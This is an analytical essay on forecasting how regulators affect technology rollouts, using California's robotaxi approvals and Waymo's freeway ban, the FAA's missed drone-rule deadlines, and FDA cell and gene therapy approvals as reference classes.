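California splits robotaxi approval between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers. To get the CPUC's approval, a company must submit a safety plan that explains, for example, how riders will find the right car and reach staff during a trip. The company must resubmit the plan if a new vehicle or area materially affects it.

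In 2026 Waymo wanted approval for both a new vehicle and a new service area. The vehicle, the Ojai, is a van that the Chinese company Zeekr builds and Waymo fits with sensors and computers in Arizona. The bare van costs about $32,000, whereas each of Waymo's Jaguars costs $150,000 to $200,000 with its equipment, so the Ojai matters a good deal to Waymo's ability to expand. The new area covered 18 counties and two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego. According to the CPUC's decision letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV cleared the van and the area on 21 November 2025. The CPUC approved them on 14 August 2026, 266 days later.

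Waymo accounts for 82 of the 266 days and the CPUC for 184. Waymo took 68 days to apply, compared with 8 or 9 days after each of the DMV's two previous expansions. CPUC staff then took 93 days to ask for more information about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders when service breaks down. Waymo replied in 14 days, and staff approved the plan 91 days after that. San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi committee had objected that robotaxis would block trams and hurt taxi drivers. Staff dismissed both protests as attempts to reopen questions the commission had already decided.

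The filing dates in this letter and in the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* also give a small reference class.

| Application | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first service | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, first service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Cruise, expansion | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 |
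| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, San José and nearby | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo, Ojai and 18 counties | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In January 2026 a forecaster could have defended two quite different approval dates. Waymo's two earlier expansions, which went through the same simplified procedure in which staff decide without a commission vote, suggested March. The median of all five earlier cases, 209 days, suggested 25 August. The estimate from all five cases turned out to be closer, perhaps by luck. The two expansions had looked more similar on paper, but neither involved a new vehicle or a jump to most of the state's population. A forecaster who considered both sets of cases would have given a range from March to September.

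The approval covered several things, and whether a working vehicle was waiting differs for each. The Ojai was waiting briefly. Waymo began charging for Ojai rides in Phoenix on 29 July, so the van was ready for paying customers 16 days before California approved it. Five days after the approval, Waymo opened the van to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Phoenix riders got full access on the same day as Californians, which suggests that the approval requirement delayed California by about three weeks, rather than the nearly seven months the application took. This estimate could be too low, because Waymo, which had close to 1,000 Ojai vans parked in Arizona in August, may have prepared more slowly while it expected a long review.

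Waymo was not ready to open in San Diego for most of the review. In November 2025 it had promised to welcome its first riders there in mid-2026 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*), but in early July it was still only about to start driving there without a human at the wheel (Aere, 2026, *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*). It opened to the public on 2 September, 19 days after approval and on the same day as in Denver and Tampa, where it had no reason to wait for the CPUC. That brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September. These four and the eleven cities open in May were still the whole list in late November. Sacramento had the same approval as San Diego but no public service, so the permit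 was not the last obstacle there.

The effect of permits is hardest to judge for Waymo's existing Jaguars in the new suburbs. They were already operating in neighboring areas, so the lack of a permit may well have kept them out since the winter. California's ride reports do not show where trips take place, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many passengers the new suburbs have added.

FutureSearch's forecast of the first paid public ride in an Ojai is a good test of the jurisdiction list. On 27 May it gave a median of 1 October 2026 and an 80% range from 20 July 2026 to 15 March 2027. The ride happened on 29 July, 64 days before the median and just inside the range. In May, FutureSearch had stressed that California had suspended its decision until at least 27 June and so could not host a launch before late July. But the question covered a first ride anywhere, and Arizona does not require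 approval of fares. FutureSearch later named the difference between the states as the factor it had given too little weight.

### Regulators that act after launch

Regulators can suspend a robotaxi service after approving it, so a forecast that treats approval as the last obstacle can be wrong. Cruise received permission to expand across San Francisco on 10 August 2023. On 2 October one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and on 24 October, 75 days after the approval, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company had misled regulators about the crash. It then stopped its service throughout the United States, including in states that had not ordered it to. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million consent order on Cruise for concealing data. About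 a year after the suspension, GM gave up robotaxis and moved the staff to driver assistance.

The DMV used the same power against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after several of its cars drove into closed construction zones, and had resumed them on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day a car appeared to try to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier restrictions and fixes had followed the incidents in May (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The ban stands until Waymo shows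 that it has corrected the fault.

In this case, the technology was not ready either. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The cars in those cities run the same software, so they share the same weakness around construction zones. The California order still mattered, because Waymo had driven on freeways until the day it arrived. FutureSearch expects paid freeway rides to resume in California around May 2027.

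The same forecaster argues that 200 million driverless miles have settled whether Waymo's technology works. The freeway ban is a reason to doubt that, as is a federal inquiry into whether a recall stopped the cars from passing school buses illegally. Smith and Wansley explain that such faults appear late because the danger lies in rare situations. A regulator can hardly judge a driving system without watching it on the road for a long time, so American agencies mostly monitor incidents and respond to them. A robotaxi forecast should allow for such responses. Since the CPUC first approved a driverless operator in June 2022, California has restricted Cruise once, in 2023, and Waymo twice, in 2026. That is about one restriction every 18 months. Three episodes from two companies make a poor reference class, especially when two of them concern the same fault, but this rate is a better estimate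 than the zero a forecaster assumes by considering only approval.

### Weekly rides after the approval

In February 2026, one of Waymo's co-CEOs set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. FutureSearch has forecast Waymo's weekly paid rides for the fourth quarter six times.

| Forecast date | Median | 80% range | News since the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 775,000 | 500,000 to 1.15 million | |
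| 6 August | 765,000 | 590,000 to 1.03 million | Second quarter flat at just over 500,000 |
| 20 August | 713,000 | 537,000 to 1.0 million | California approval; data showing fewer trips |
| 16 October | 750,000 | 550,000 to 980,000 | Four more cities open |
| 14 November | 770,000 | 520,000 to 1.06 million | Freeway ban in force but not yet public |
| 26 November | 650,000 | 510,000 to 880,000 | Freeway ban made public on 17 November |

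In August, FutureSearch cut its median by 52,000 rides just after California lifted the restriction on the new van and the new area, though a reader who blamed the regulator would have expected an increase. New state data showed California trips falling from 47,205 a day in April to 44,964 in June, and FutureSearch gave this more weight than the approval. The approval probably also had little effect because FutureSearch already expected it. As of 6 August, the CPUC's suspension could not run past 25 September without a further extension, so FutureSearch had most likely counted on approval when it made its year-end forecast.

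Trips did fall, but they recovered by September, when Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 357,000 a week, compared with 315,000 in June and roughly 288,000 in July and August, during the freeway pause. September's rise followed the return to freeways, the CPUC approval and the arrival of the Ojai, all within about three weeks, so no one can say how much the approval contributed. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9% between the second and third quarters, which suggests that Waymo was not short of cars, although some of that driving may have been preparation for new areas.

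The ban of 11 November seems to have changed the forecast more than the approval did. Within nine days of the news, FutureSearch cut its median by 120,000 rides and put the chance of reaching a million at about 1 in 14, down from 1 in 8 in early August. The spring pause gives some idea of the possible loss, since weekly rides in California in July and August were about 13% below their April peak. If freeway rides stay suspended until May 2027, the effect will last much longer than the Ojai's three-week wait.

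### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel what share of US ride-hailing trips would go to autonomous vehicles of Level 4 or above, which need no human to take over within the conditions they are built for. These vehicles provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024, and the median expert forecast about 20% for 2030. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, meaning someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Mayland's median for 2030 was 17.3%, close to the experts', but his median for 2027 was 2.2%, compared with their 7.3%.

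Mayland's figures come from doubling 0.27% every year, which gives 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. The experts' medians imply that the share triples each year until 2027 and then grows by about 40% a year. Mayland attributed the difference partly to regulation, since companies would have to go "from city to city" and deal with one set of rules after another, and partly to physical barriers such as factories and capital. He added that forecasts could be wrong if permissive regulators let Tesla turn its existing cars into robotaxis overnight, or if an accident provoked a backlash that set the industry's growth back by a year.

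The 2026 record favours Mayland's number for 2027. In October 2024 Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week. If the ride-hailing market has stayed the same size and other companies still have few robotaxis, Waymo needs about 1.2 million rides a week to reach a 2.2% share, and about 4 million to reach 7.3%. FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2026 is roughly 1.2% of the market, a little ahead of the doubling path.

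The evidence gives less support to regulation as the explanation. A Waymo car makes about 20 trips a day, so 4 million weekly rides would take about 29,000 cars. The company had roughly 3,600 in mid-2026 and was adding at most 300 a month. At that pace it would have about 9,000 by the end of 2027, enough for about 1.26 million rides a week, or 2.3% of the market. Fleet size alone therefore gives almost exactly Mayland's forecast, without assuming any regulatory delay. Waymo also opened in four cities between May and mid-September, which suggests that local approval was not holding it back.

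In the survey behind McKinsey's *Where to next?*, people in the industry also ranked cost as clearly the biggest problem in developing automated driving, with liability and regulation in the middle. The question covered driver assistance as well as robotaxis, so it is only a rough guide. The date by which the experts expected large-scale robotaxi service had slipped from 2029 to 2030 since the 2023 survey. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also attributes the slow pace to high costs. It forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, with Europe cautious until at least 2030. Apollo Go's 22 cities and Waymo's 15 already come close to the bottom of that range if cities with only a handful of cars are counted, but the total is far below it if they are excluded.

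Much older forecasts now look far too high, however they are interpreted. In 2017 the consulting firm BCG suggested that shared self-driving electric cars could cover a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030, according to METRO Magazine. Robotaxis make about 1% of ride-hailing trips, and ride-hailing is a small part of all driving.

The rule most likely to change forecasts of fleet size is an import restriction rather than a road safety rule. Because the body of Waymo's Ojai comes from China, two senators have proposed a ban on imports of Chinese-linked vehicles. FutureSearch puts the chance of some federal restriction on Ojai imports before 30 June 2027 at 48%, up from 15% in May. Waymo's substitute is a Hyundai built in Georgia, and the median forecast for its first paid ride is July 2027, with an 80% range from April 2027 to January 2028. A list of approvals that covered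 only state transport agencies would miss the import risk, which affects vehicle supply in every state at once.

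## Compare official timetables with the record: drones

Unlike robotaxi forecasters, who mostly had to guess how long an agency would take, drone forecasters had official dates, because Congress has twice ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to finish drone rules by a set day. A forecaster can treat such a deadline as a prediction and score it. The first step is to list every deadline the agency has had for similar work, including routine ones, and the date each task was finished. The delays then serve as a reference class for the next deadline, with unfinished tasks counted at their delay so far.

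### What the 2012 law promised

The U.S. Congress's *H. R. 658*, which became law on 14 February 2012, called for the safe integration of civil drones into American airspace by 30 September 2015. It also required a rule for drones under 55 pounds. Brookings (2012) described the law as allowing much wider drone use "by a date certain".

The industry planned around that date. In March 2013 its trade association, AUVSI, forecast more than 70,000 new jobs in the first three years after integration in 2015, and said that each year of delay would cost the economy over $10 billion. Delay would cause that loss only if regulation were the sole obstacle. In December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told *60 Minutes* that drones might deliver packages in four or five years. He expected FAA rules in 2015 at the earliest and thought even that was a little optimistic.

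In August 2012 the FAA's acting head also affirmed that the agency would meet its goals. Five days later it missed the deadline for setting up six test sites (Magnuson, 2012, *FAA misses first unmanned Aviation deadline*). A 2014 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, lists all 17 drone tasks in the law, nine of which had fallen due by then. The table adds the two that mattered most to companies.

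| Task | Due | Done | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements to simplify permits for public bodies | 14 May 2012 | March 2013 | 10 months |
| Arctic flight plan | 12 August 2012 | 1 November 2012 | 3 months |
| Decision on which drones could fly before the rules | 12 August 2012 | July 2013 | 11 months |
| Choice of six test sites | 12 August 2012 | 30 December 2013 | 17 months |
| Guidance for public bodies | 10 November 2012 | 22 January 2013 | 2 months |
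| Comprehensive plan | 10 November 2012 | November 2013 | 12 months |
| Plan sent to Congress | 14 February 2013 | 6 November 2013 | 9 months |
| Five-year roadmap | 14 February 2013 | 7 November 2013 | 9 months |
| First test site working | 14 February 2013 | April 2014 | 14 months |
| Final rule on small drones | 14 August 2014 | 21 June 2016 | 22 months |
| Safe integration | 30 September 2015 | Not complete | At least 134 months |

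The median slip across the eleven tasks is 11 months, and the range is 3 to 22 months with the shortest and longest slips left out. The slips are not independent, because several tasks waited for the same plan to pass through other government departments. Most of the tasks produced documents rather than rules.

The last row depends on what counts as integration. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA argued that the law required "safe – not full – integration" by 2015, which would let it claim success with a few test sites and a small-drone rule. It has never described integration as finished, and its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes the agency as working "toward full integration". A company that planned nationwide deliveries for October 2015 had assumed full integration by then.

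The small-drone rule's measured delay depends on which deadline is used. The auditors put the deadline at August 2014, but the law set it at 18 months after the comprehensive plan reached Congress. The plan arrived nine months late, which moved the legal deadline to 6 May 2015 and cut the measured delay from 22 months to 13. Forecasters should measure delays from the dates that applied when the law passed, because otherwise a delay in one step makes the next step look less late.

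The FAA's forecasts improved as the small-drone rule neared completion. In June 2014 the agency expected to publish the proposed rule that year, but it did so in February 2015, two months late. When it missed the integration deadline in the autumn of 2015, a spokesperson said the final rule should be in place "late next spring", according to RCFP, a press-freedom group. The agency issued the rule on 21 June 2016, and it took effect that August. By the time of the second forecast, the FAA had published its proposal and could read the objections.

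### The rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. Long-distance deliveries and pipeline inspections involve flying beyond the pilot's sight. In June 2021 the FAA set up a committee that included Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone company. The committee's 70 recommendations became the basis of a proposed rule called Part 108, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS.

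Congress set deadlines for Part 108 in a law of 16 May 2024. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) described them in an October letter as four months for a proposal and twenty for a final rule. Officials and the president added their own dates.

| Who set the date | Event | Due | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA head Steve Dickson | Proposal | End of 2022 | 7 August 2025 | 31 months |
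| Congress | Proposal | 16 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 months |
| FAA deputy head Katie Thomson | Proposal | End of 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 7 months |
| Executive order | Proposal | 6 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 1 month |
| Congress, counting from the law | Final rule | 16 January 2026 | In review on 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months |
| Executive order | Final rule | 1 February 2026 | In review on 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months |
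| Congress, counting from the proposal | Final rule | 7 December 2026 | In review on 3 December 2026 | Not yet due |

Drone Pilot Ground School (2026), a training company, recounts Dickson's promise. Thomson made her promise in 2024, when she also said the final rule was on track for January 2026 (Magill, 2024). She had already postponed the proposal by more than three months without postponing the final rule, so her forecast allowed about a year for work that Congress had given 16 months.

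The White House's *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), dated 6 June 2025, set an even more ambitious timetable. It gave the FAA 30 days to publish a proposed rule and 240 days to publish a final one, "as appropriate". That left seven months between the proposal and the final rule, a step that had taken 16 months for the small-drone rule, from February 2015 to June 2016. A forecast based only on that precedent would have put the final Part 108 rule in November 2026 if the proposal came out on time, and in December 2026 at the earliest once it came out in August 2025.

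In May 2024 a forecaster could also have used the 2012 record, adding its median delay of 11 months to the proposal deadline. That would have given 16 August 2025, nine days from the actual date. Such accuracy is luck, but the forecast would have been seven months closer than Thomson's. The same correction puts the final rule at 16 December 2026, with a range from April 2026 to November 2027.

Some of that range had passed by early December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that checks major rules. The FAA had sent it there on 10 July. Commercial UAV News says such a review lasts 90 days, but this one had lasted 146. The White House took 78 days to clear the proposal, from 13 May to 30 July 2025, by the dates in Chemical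 Facility Security News' *OMB Approves Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations NPRM* (2025), and the FAA published it eight days later. With the same eight-day gap, the office would have had to clear the final rule by 29 November for publication by 7 December. The FAA could announce the rule before publishing it, but with four days left it was likely to miss the deadline.

The forecast then needs revising. Six of the eleven tasks from 2012 slipped by more than the final rule had so far. Their median delay was about 15 months, which would put publication in the spring of 2027. Since the rule has reached the last step before publication, a forecast median in the first quarter of 2027 is easier to defend. The upper end of the range should stay in late 2027, because the White House can send the rule back to the agency.

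### The right-of-way dispute

Under current rules, a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. The proposal would give Part 108 drones "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft", according to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A crewed aircraft would still have priority if it was broadcasting its position, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, taking off or landing, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

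A drone has no pilot aboard to watch for other aircraft. It can detect aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters lack this equipment and are not required to carry it at low altitude. Somebody has to pay to close this gap. Drone companies want more crewed aircraft to broadcast. Many private pilots answer that drones should carry sensors that can find any aircraft, and that a pilot cannot easily yield to a drone that is hard to see. Some drone makers reply that such sensors are expensive and unproven.

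CSIS thinks the proposal is badly targeted. It would require drones to detect silent aircraft only near busier airports and over the most densely populated areas, but population density is a poor guide to where aircraft fly. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over sparsely populated land. CSIS would require independent detection wherever a drone is likely to meet a silent aircraft. That would be safer but would probably make rural deliveries more expensive.

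More than half of about 3,100 comments on the proposal touched on right of way. The FAA at first refused requests for a longer comment period because of the executive order's deadline (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). It then reopened comments on right of way from 28 January to 11 February 2026, ending ten days after that deadline. DroneXL, a drone news site, treats the right-of-way dispute as the real reason for the delay.

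The dispute explains only part of the delay. Between 1 February and 3 December the rule spent 159 days with the FAA and 146 with the White House. The dispute probably accounts for much of the time at the FAA. The time at the White House is harder to explain, because the text is not public and the reviewers may be arguing about costs, security or foreign-made drones.

The dispute also has an engineering cause. In 2014, experts told the auditors that detecting and avoiding other aircraft was the most pressing technical challenge to integration. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the FAA wanted a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, but had set no technical milestones for it. If drones could reliably detect every aircraft, the FAA would have little need to change which aircraft must yield. Better sensors would therefore have led to an earlier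 rule, so the regulatory delay is partly a technical one.

### What waivers allowed

The FAA let companies fly drones commercially before it finished its general rules. By October 2015, with the small-drone rule still months away, it had granted more than 1,700 exemptions to commercial operators (Vegetable Growers News, 2015). By December 2025 it had approved over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, GAO reports. Most rely on ADS-B to detect other aircraft, and the largest, held by the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, covers 377 square miles. The FAA has also run trials with state, local and tribal governments since 2017. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a new round with eight more participants, so the agency is still adding case-by-case permissions while it finishes the general rule.

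Delivery companies mostly use a related route, an air-carrier certificate like a small airline's, along with exemptions from rules written for aircraft with people aboard. Wing received its certificate in April 2019 and began delivering to the public in Christiansburg, Virginia, that October. A forecaster who assumed that deliveries would begin only when the general rule took effect would already be off by more than seven years.

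Amazon was slower, launching 48 months late. Bezos's forecast expired after five years, in December 2018, and the company made its first public deliveries in the United States in December 2022, in California and Texas. It asked the FAA for the exemptions it needed in the summer of 2019, about seven months after the forecast expired. The agency granted the certificate in August 2020, about 13 months later, and Amazon took another 28 months to launch. Amazon was not responsible for all of that last delay, because it still needed the FAA to accept its aircraft and sites, but it was also repairing a drone that kept crashing in tests. Wing launched six months after receiving its certificate from the same regulator.

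Comparing how much the companies deliver is difficult, because they announce totals at moments of their own choosing and usually combine countries. Three announcements show the scale:

| Company | Deliveries | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 100,000 | August 2021 | Worldwide, mostly Australia |
| Zipline | 1 million | April 2024 | Worldwide, mostly Africa |
| Amazon | About 100 | May 2023 | United States |

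Amazon had planned 10,000 drone deliveries for 2023. Its permission then restricted flights over roads and people, and the FAA required it to use ground observers until May 2024. These restrictions help explain why it made so few deliveries. A waiver can allow a company to launch a service but be too narrow to test how many people want it.

### Drone numbers outran the forecasts

Early forecasts of how many drones Americans would own erred in the opposite direction and were too low. In 2014 the FAA expected about 7,500 active drones in the United States within five years. In March 2017, after the small-drone rule, it forecast 442,000 commercial drones for 2021, but it later estimated that there were about 622,000 at the end of that year. In 2025 it forecast more than a million by the end of the year and 1.18 million by 2029. AUVSI counted over a million registrations across some 40,000 organisations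 in early 2026, so the forecast for the end of 2025 looks about right, although some registered drones may no longer fly.

When the 2014 forecast was made, commercial flights needed individual permission and a typical drone was expensive. Cheap camera drones then arrived, and the 2016 rule made it legal to use them for work without a waiver. The result suggests that the FAA's earlier permission requirement had held back photography, surveying and inspection, since the customers and aircraft were ready. There was no similar surge in package delivery. A single forecast for "drones" would have hidden this difference, and the fleet figures can't be used to predict deliveries.

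### Earlier permission abroad

Australia is the closest comparison. Wing opened in Logan, a city of over 300,000 people near Brisbane, in September 2019, a month before it opened in Christiansburg. The company and the technology were the same, and both countries approved the flights case by case. By August 2021, Wing had passed 100,000 deliveries worldwide, more than half of them made in Logan in the previous eight months. Deliveries grew faster in Logan than in Virginia.

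The two places differ in more than permission. Christiansburg has about 22,000 people, so Wing had far fewer possible customers there. Australia's regulator may have allowed more flights, but Wing also chose to put its main effort into a large suburb. The comparison would be stronger if Wing had opened in an American suburb of similar size that year.

Rwanda let Zipline fly blood to hospitals in October 2016, more than three years before the company's first regular long-distance flights in the United States, in North Carolina in May 2020. Earlier permission brought the launch forward and helped Zipline make most of its first million deliveries in Africa. But hospitals on bad roads need blood urgently, and governments pay for it. An American household ordering takeout usually has a car, a shop nearby and a courier who can carry more than a drone can. Applying Rwanda's growth rate to American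 shopping would make the forecast too high, even if the FAA copied Rwanda's rules.

### Rule, cost and demand

The missing rule explains almost none of the delay to launch, since companies could launch under waivers and exemptions. It matters more for scale, partly because it keeps costs high. In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that a drone delivery cost about $13.50, with labour making up as much as 95%. If one person could supervise 20 drones, the cost would fall to between $1.50 and $2. Waivers often limit how many drones one person may oversee, or require people on the ground to watch the sky, so they account for some of the high cost. A general rule would let companies spread staff over many more flights, provided their software is good enough.

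Deliveries in Logan give a rough idea of what would remain. The 50,000 deliveries there in eight months amount to 75,000 a year, or about one for every four residents. At that rate, the whole United States would order around 84 million a year. If only a third of Logan's residents could use the service, the rate among those who could was three times higher, and the national total would be about 250 million. Amazon's target is 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade. Permission as generous as Logan's across the country would therefore close at most half of the gap between today's small numbers and that target, and cost and demand would account for the rest.

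The estimate is crude. It may be too high, because Logan's orders came during the pandemic and a suburb suits drones better than a farm or a city of tower blocks. A wider choice of goods or faster flights could make it too low. But it separates a forecast of the rule from a forecast of deliveries, which AUVSI's 2013 figures did not.

After the rule is published, operators will still have to obtain approvals under the new system, so the market will not open immediately. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for commercial scale. It could also stop some flights at first. DroneXL reports that the proposal would abolish the existing waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and that Pilot Institute, a pilot-training company, warned it would ground operators who have flown safely for years but cannot afford highly automated drones. A forecaster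 should check whether the final text keeps those waivers before raising any estimate for 2027.

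## Count the products that reach the regulator: gene therapy

Drone companies could fly under waivers while the FAA wrote its rules, but a company with a gene therapy needs approval from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, before selling the product. A gene therapy treats a disease by adding a gene to the patient's cells or altering one. The FDA groups these products with cell therapies, in which doctors give the patient living cells. Because every product needs the FDA's approval, people readily blame the agency when few reach the market.

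A forecaster can check that by following a group of products through trials in people, application to the agency, approval, and use in patients, counting how many reach each stage and noting why the others stopped. If most stop before their makers apply, a quicker review would add few products. The forecaster also records dates, because a company can often fix a refused application and win approval later.

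### The FDA's forecast for 2025

On 15 January 2019 Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, and Peter Marks, who ran its centre for biological products, predicted that the agency would approve 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year by 2025. *FDA Announces New Policies to Advance Cell and Gene Therapies* (Werner and Klock, 2019) reports that they also expected more than 200 applications a year to start human trials by 2020. According to Global Genes, a patient organisation, the agency already had more than 800 such applications on file. It had approved only 16 products, and Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019) reported that it was hiring 50 more clinical reviewers to reach the predicted rate.

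The table below, used to score the forecast, counts each product in the FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* once, in the year of its first US approval, and ignores later approvals for new uses. It adds Fayuvi, whose approval letter of 17 September 2026 appears in the FDA's *What's New for Biologics*.

| Year | Approvals | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | Zolgensma |
| 2020 | 1 | Tecartus |
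| 2021 | 4 | Abecma, Breyanzi, Rethymic, StrataGraft |
| 2022 | 5 | Adstiladrin, Carvykti, Hemgenix, Skysona, Zynteglo |
| 2023 | 7 | Casgevy, Elevidys, Lantidra, Lyfgenia, Omisirge, Roctavian, Vyjuvek |
| 2024 | 9 | Amtagvi, Aucatzyl, Beqvez, Kebilidi, Lenmeldy, Regenecyte, Ryoncil, Symvess, Tecelra |
| 2025 | 5 | Encelto, Itvisma, Papzimeos, Waskyra, Zevaskyn |
| 2026, to 23 September | 6 | Fayuvi, Genglycos, Kresladi, Otarmeni, Tregzi, Tudriqev |

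Published totals match these counts. The number of approved products rose from 16 in January 2019 to 34 by the end of 2023, according to Biocompare's *Guide to Cell and Gene Therapy*, and to 48 by January 2026, according to RAPS's *Strategic regulatory intelligence for cell and gene therapies*. The FDA therefore approved five products in 2025, half the minimum of ten it had forecast, and came closest to ten in 2024.

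The total depends on the counting rule. Itvisma contains the same gene therapy as Zolgensma but goes into the spinal fluid instead of a vein, so counting only new substances would give four approvals for 2025. The FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* includes a processed human nerve graft that the cell and gene therapy list omits, and counting it would give six. Regenecyte is one of nine cord blood products on that list, and few people would call it a gene therapy. Some counts also include new uses of approved products, such as the FDA's (2026) extension of Casgevy, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders, to children as young as two in July 2026.

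NEWDIGS, a research group at Tufts Medical Center in Boston that studies how to pay for these treatments, counts only "durable" therapies, which work for at least 18 months after one treatment. Its projection from data to the end of 2023 starts from 34 approvals. The match with the FDA list's total is a coincidence, because the 34 approvals in the projection are uses of only 21 products.

### How many approvals the trials could yield

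Gottlieb and Marks based their prediction on the products then in trials and on past success rates. They expected 200 new applications and ten to twenty approvals a year, which implies a sensible success rate of 5% to 10%. *Mapping the clinical development trajectory of cell and gene therapy products* (Elsallab, Ouvina and colleagues, 2024) followed 995 products that entered trials between 1993 and 2023 and estimated a 5.3% chance of approval. At that rate, 200 applications would lead to about eleven approvals.

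The forecast's date was its weaker part. Parexel, a contract research firm, found that twelve therapies approved between 2017 and 2022 took a median of 6.9 years from their first trials to approval. At that pace, trial applications filed in 2020 would lead to approvals around 2027. The products approved in 2025 came mostly from trials that began around 2018, before the FDA made its forecast, so extra reviewers could not add to their number.

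As another check, applying the 5.3% to the 800 applications already on file gives 42 products, or about five or six a year from January 2019 to late September 2026. The FDA approved 38 in that period. The match is partly luck, because universities file many applications with no plan to sell anything, and some of the 38 entered trials after 2019. A forecaster also could not have known the 5.3% in 2019, because it appeared five years later and includes many of the same products.

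Published success rates differ enough to change a forecast severalfold. NEWDIGS's *Are Cell and Gene Therapy programs a better bet* (2023) gives 27.6% for gene therapies against rare diseases and 17.2% for blood cancer treatments such as CAR-T, which uses immune cells re-engineered to attack the tumour. Elsallab and colleagues put CAR-T at 13.6% and all cancer programmes at 3.2%. The estimates differ partly because the teams include different products and treat unfinished work differently. NEWDIGS used only trials whose next step was known, and warned that this could favour successes. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene therapies for rare diseases twice as likely to win FDA nod* reports that the NEWDIGS figure for rare diseases was 19% after the group extended its data from 2020 to 2023. A forecaster who applied the older 27.6% to all 200 applications would expect 55 approvals a year.

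### How the NEWDIGS model works

NEWDIGS builds its own forecast therapy by therapy, as its *Estimation methodology* explains. The researchers list every durable therapy in trials and the disease it targets. They use completed trials to estimate how long each of the three phases lasts and how often a therapy that finishes one phase starts the next. They calculate separate success rates for blood cancers, solid tumours, rare inherited diseases and more common diseases.

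The model then moves each therapy forward a year at a time. Each year, its current trial may end. If the trial succeeds, the next one begins, and if it fails, the programme stops. Suppose a therapy has just entered phase 2, and each trial has a 40% chance of ending in any given year. Half of completed phase 2 trials lead to phase 3, and 70% of completed phase 3 trials lead to approval. The therapy has a 35% chance of eventually winning approval, but only a 12% chance within three years and 23% within five.

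NEWDIGS typically repeats this simulation a million times. The share of runs in which a therapy is approved in 2028 is its probability of approval that year, and the sum of these probabilities across all the therapies is the expected number of approvals.

For each approved therapy, the researchers estimate how many people have the disease and how many develop it each year. They then apply an S-shaped adoption curve, which depends on the assumed maximum share of eligible patients who will ever receive the therapy and the assumed time needed to reach that share, from one to seven years. The simulation gives a range for the approvals, but each run uses one fixed set of adoption assumptions. NEWDIGS describes adoption as the model's key uncertainty because there is little past data on such products.

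Some modeling choices make the predicted approvals come too early. The duration estimates are too short because they exclude trials that are still running, including some of the slowest. The model also starts each new trial as soon as the previous one succeeds, although companies often need months to raise money or prepare a factory. But the model leaves out therapies that have not yet reached human trials, which makes the forecast too low for later years.

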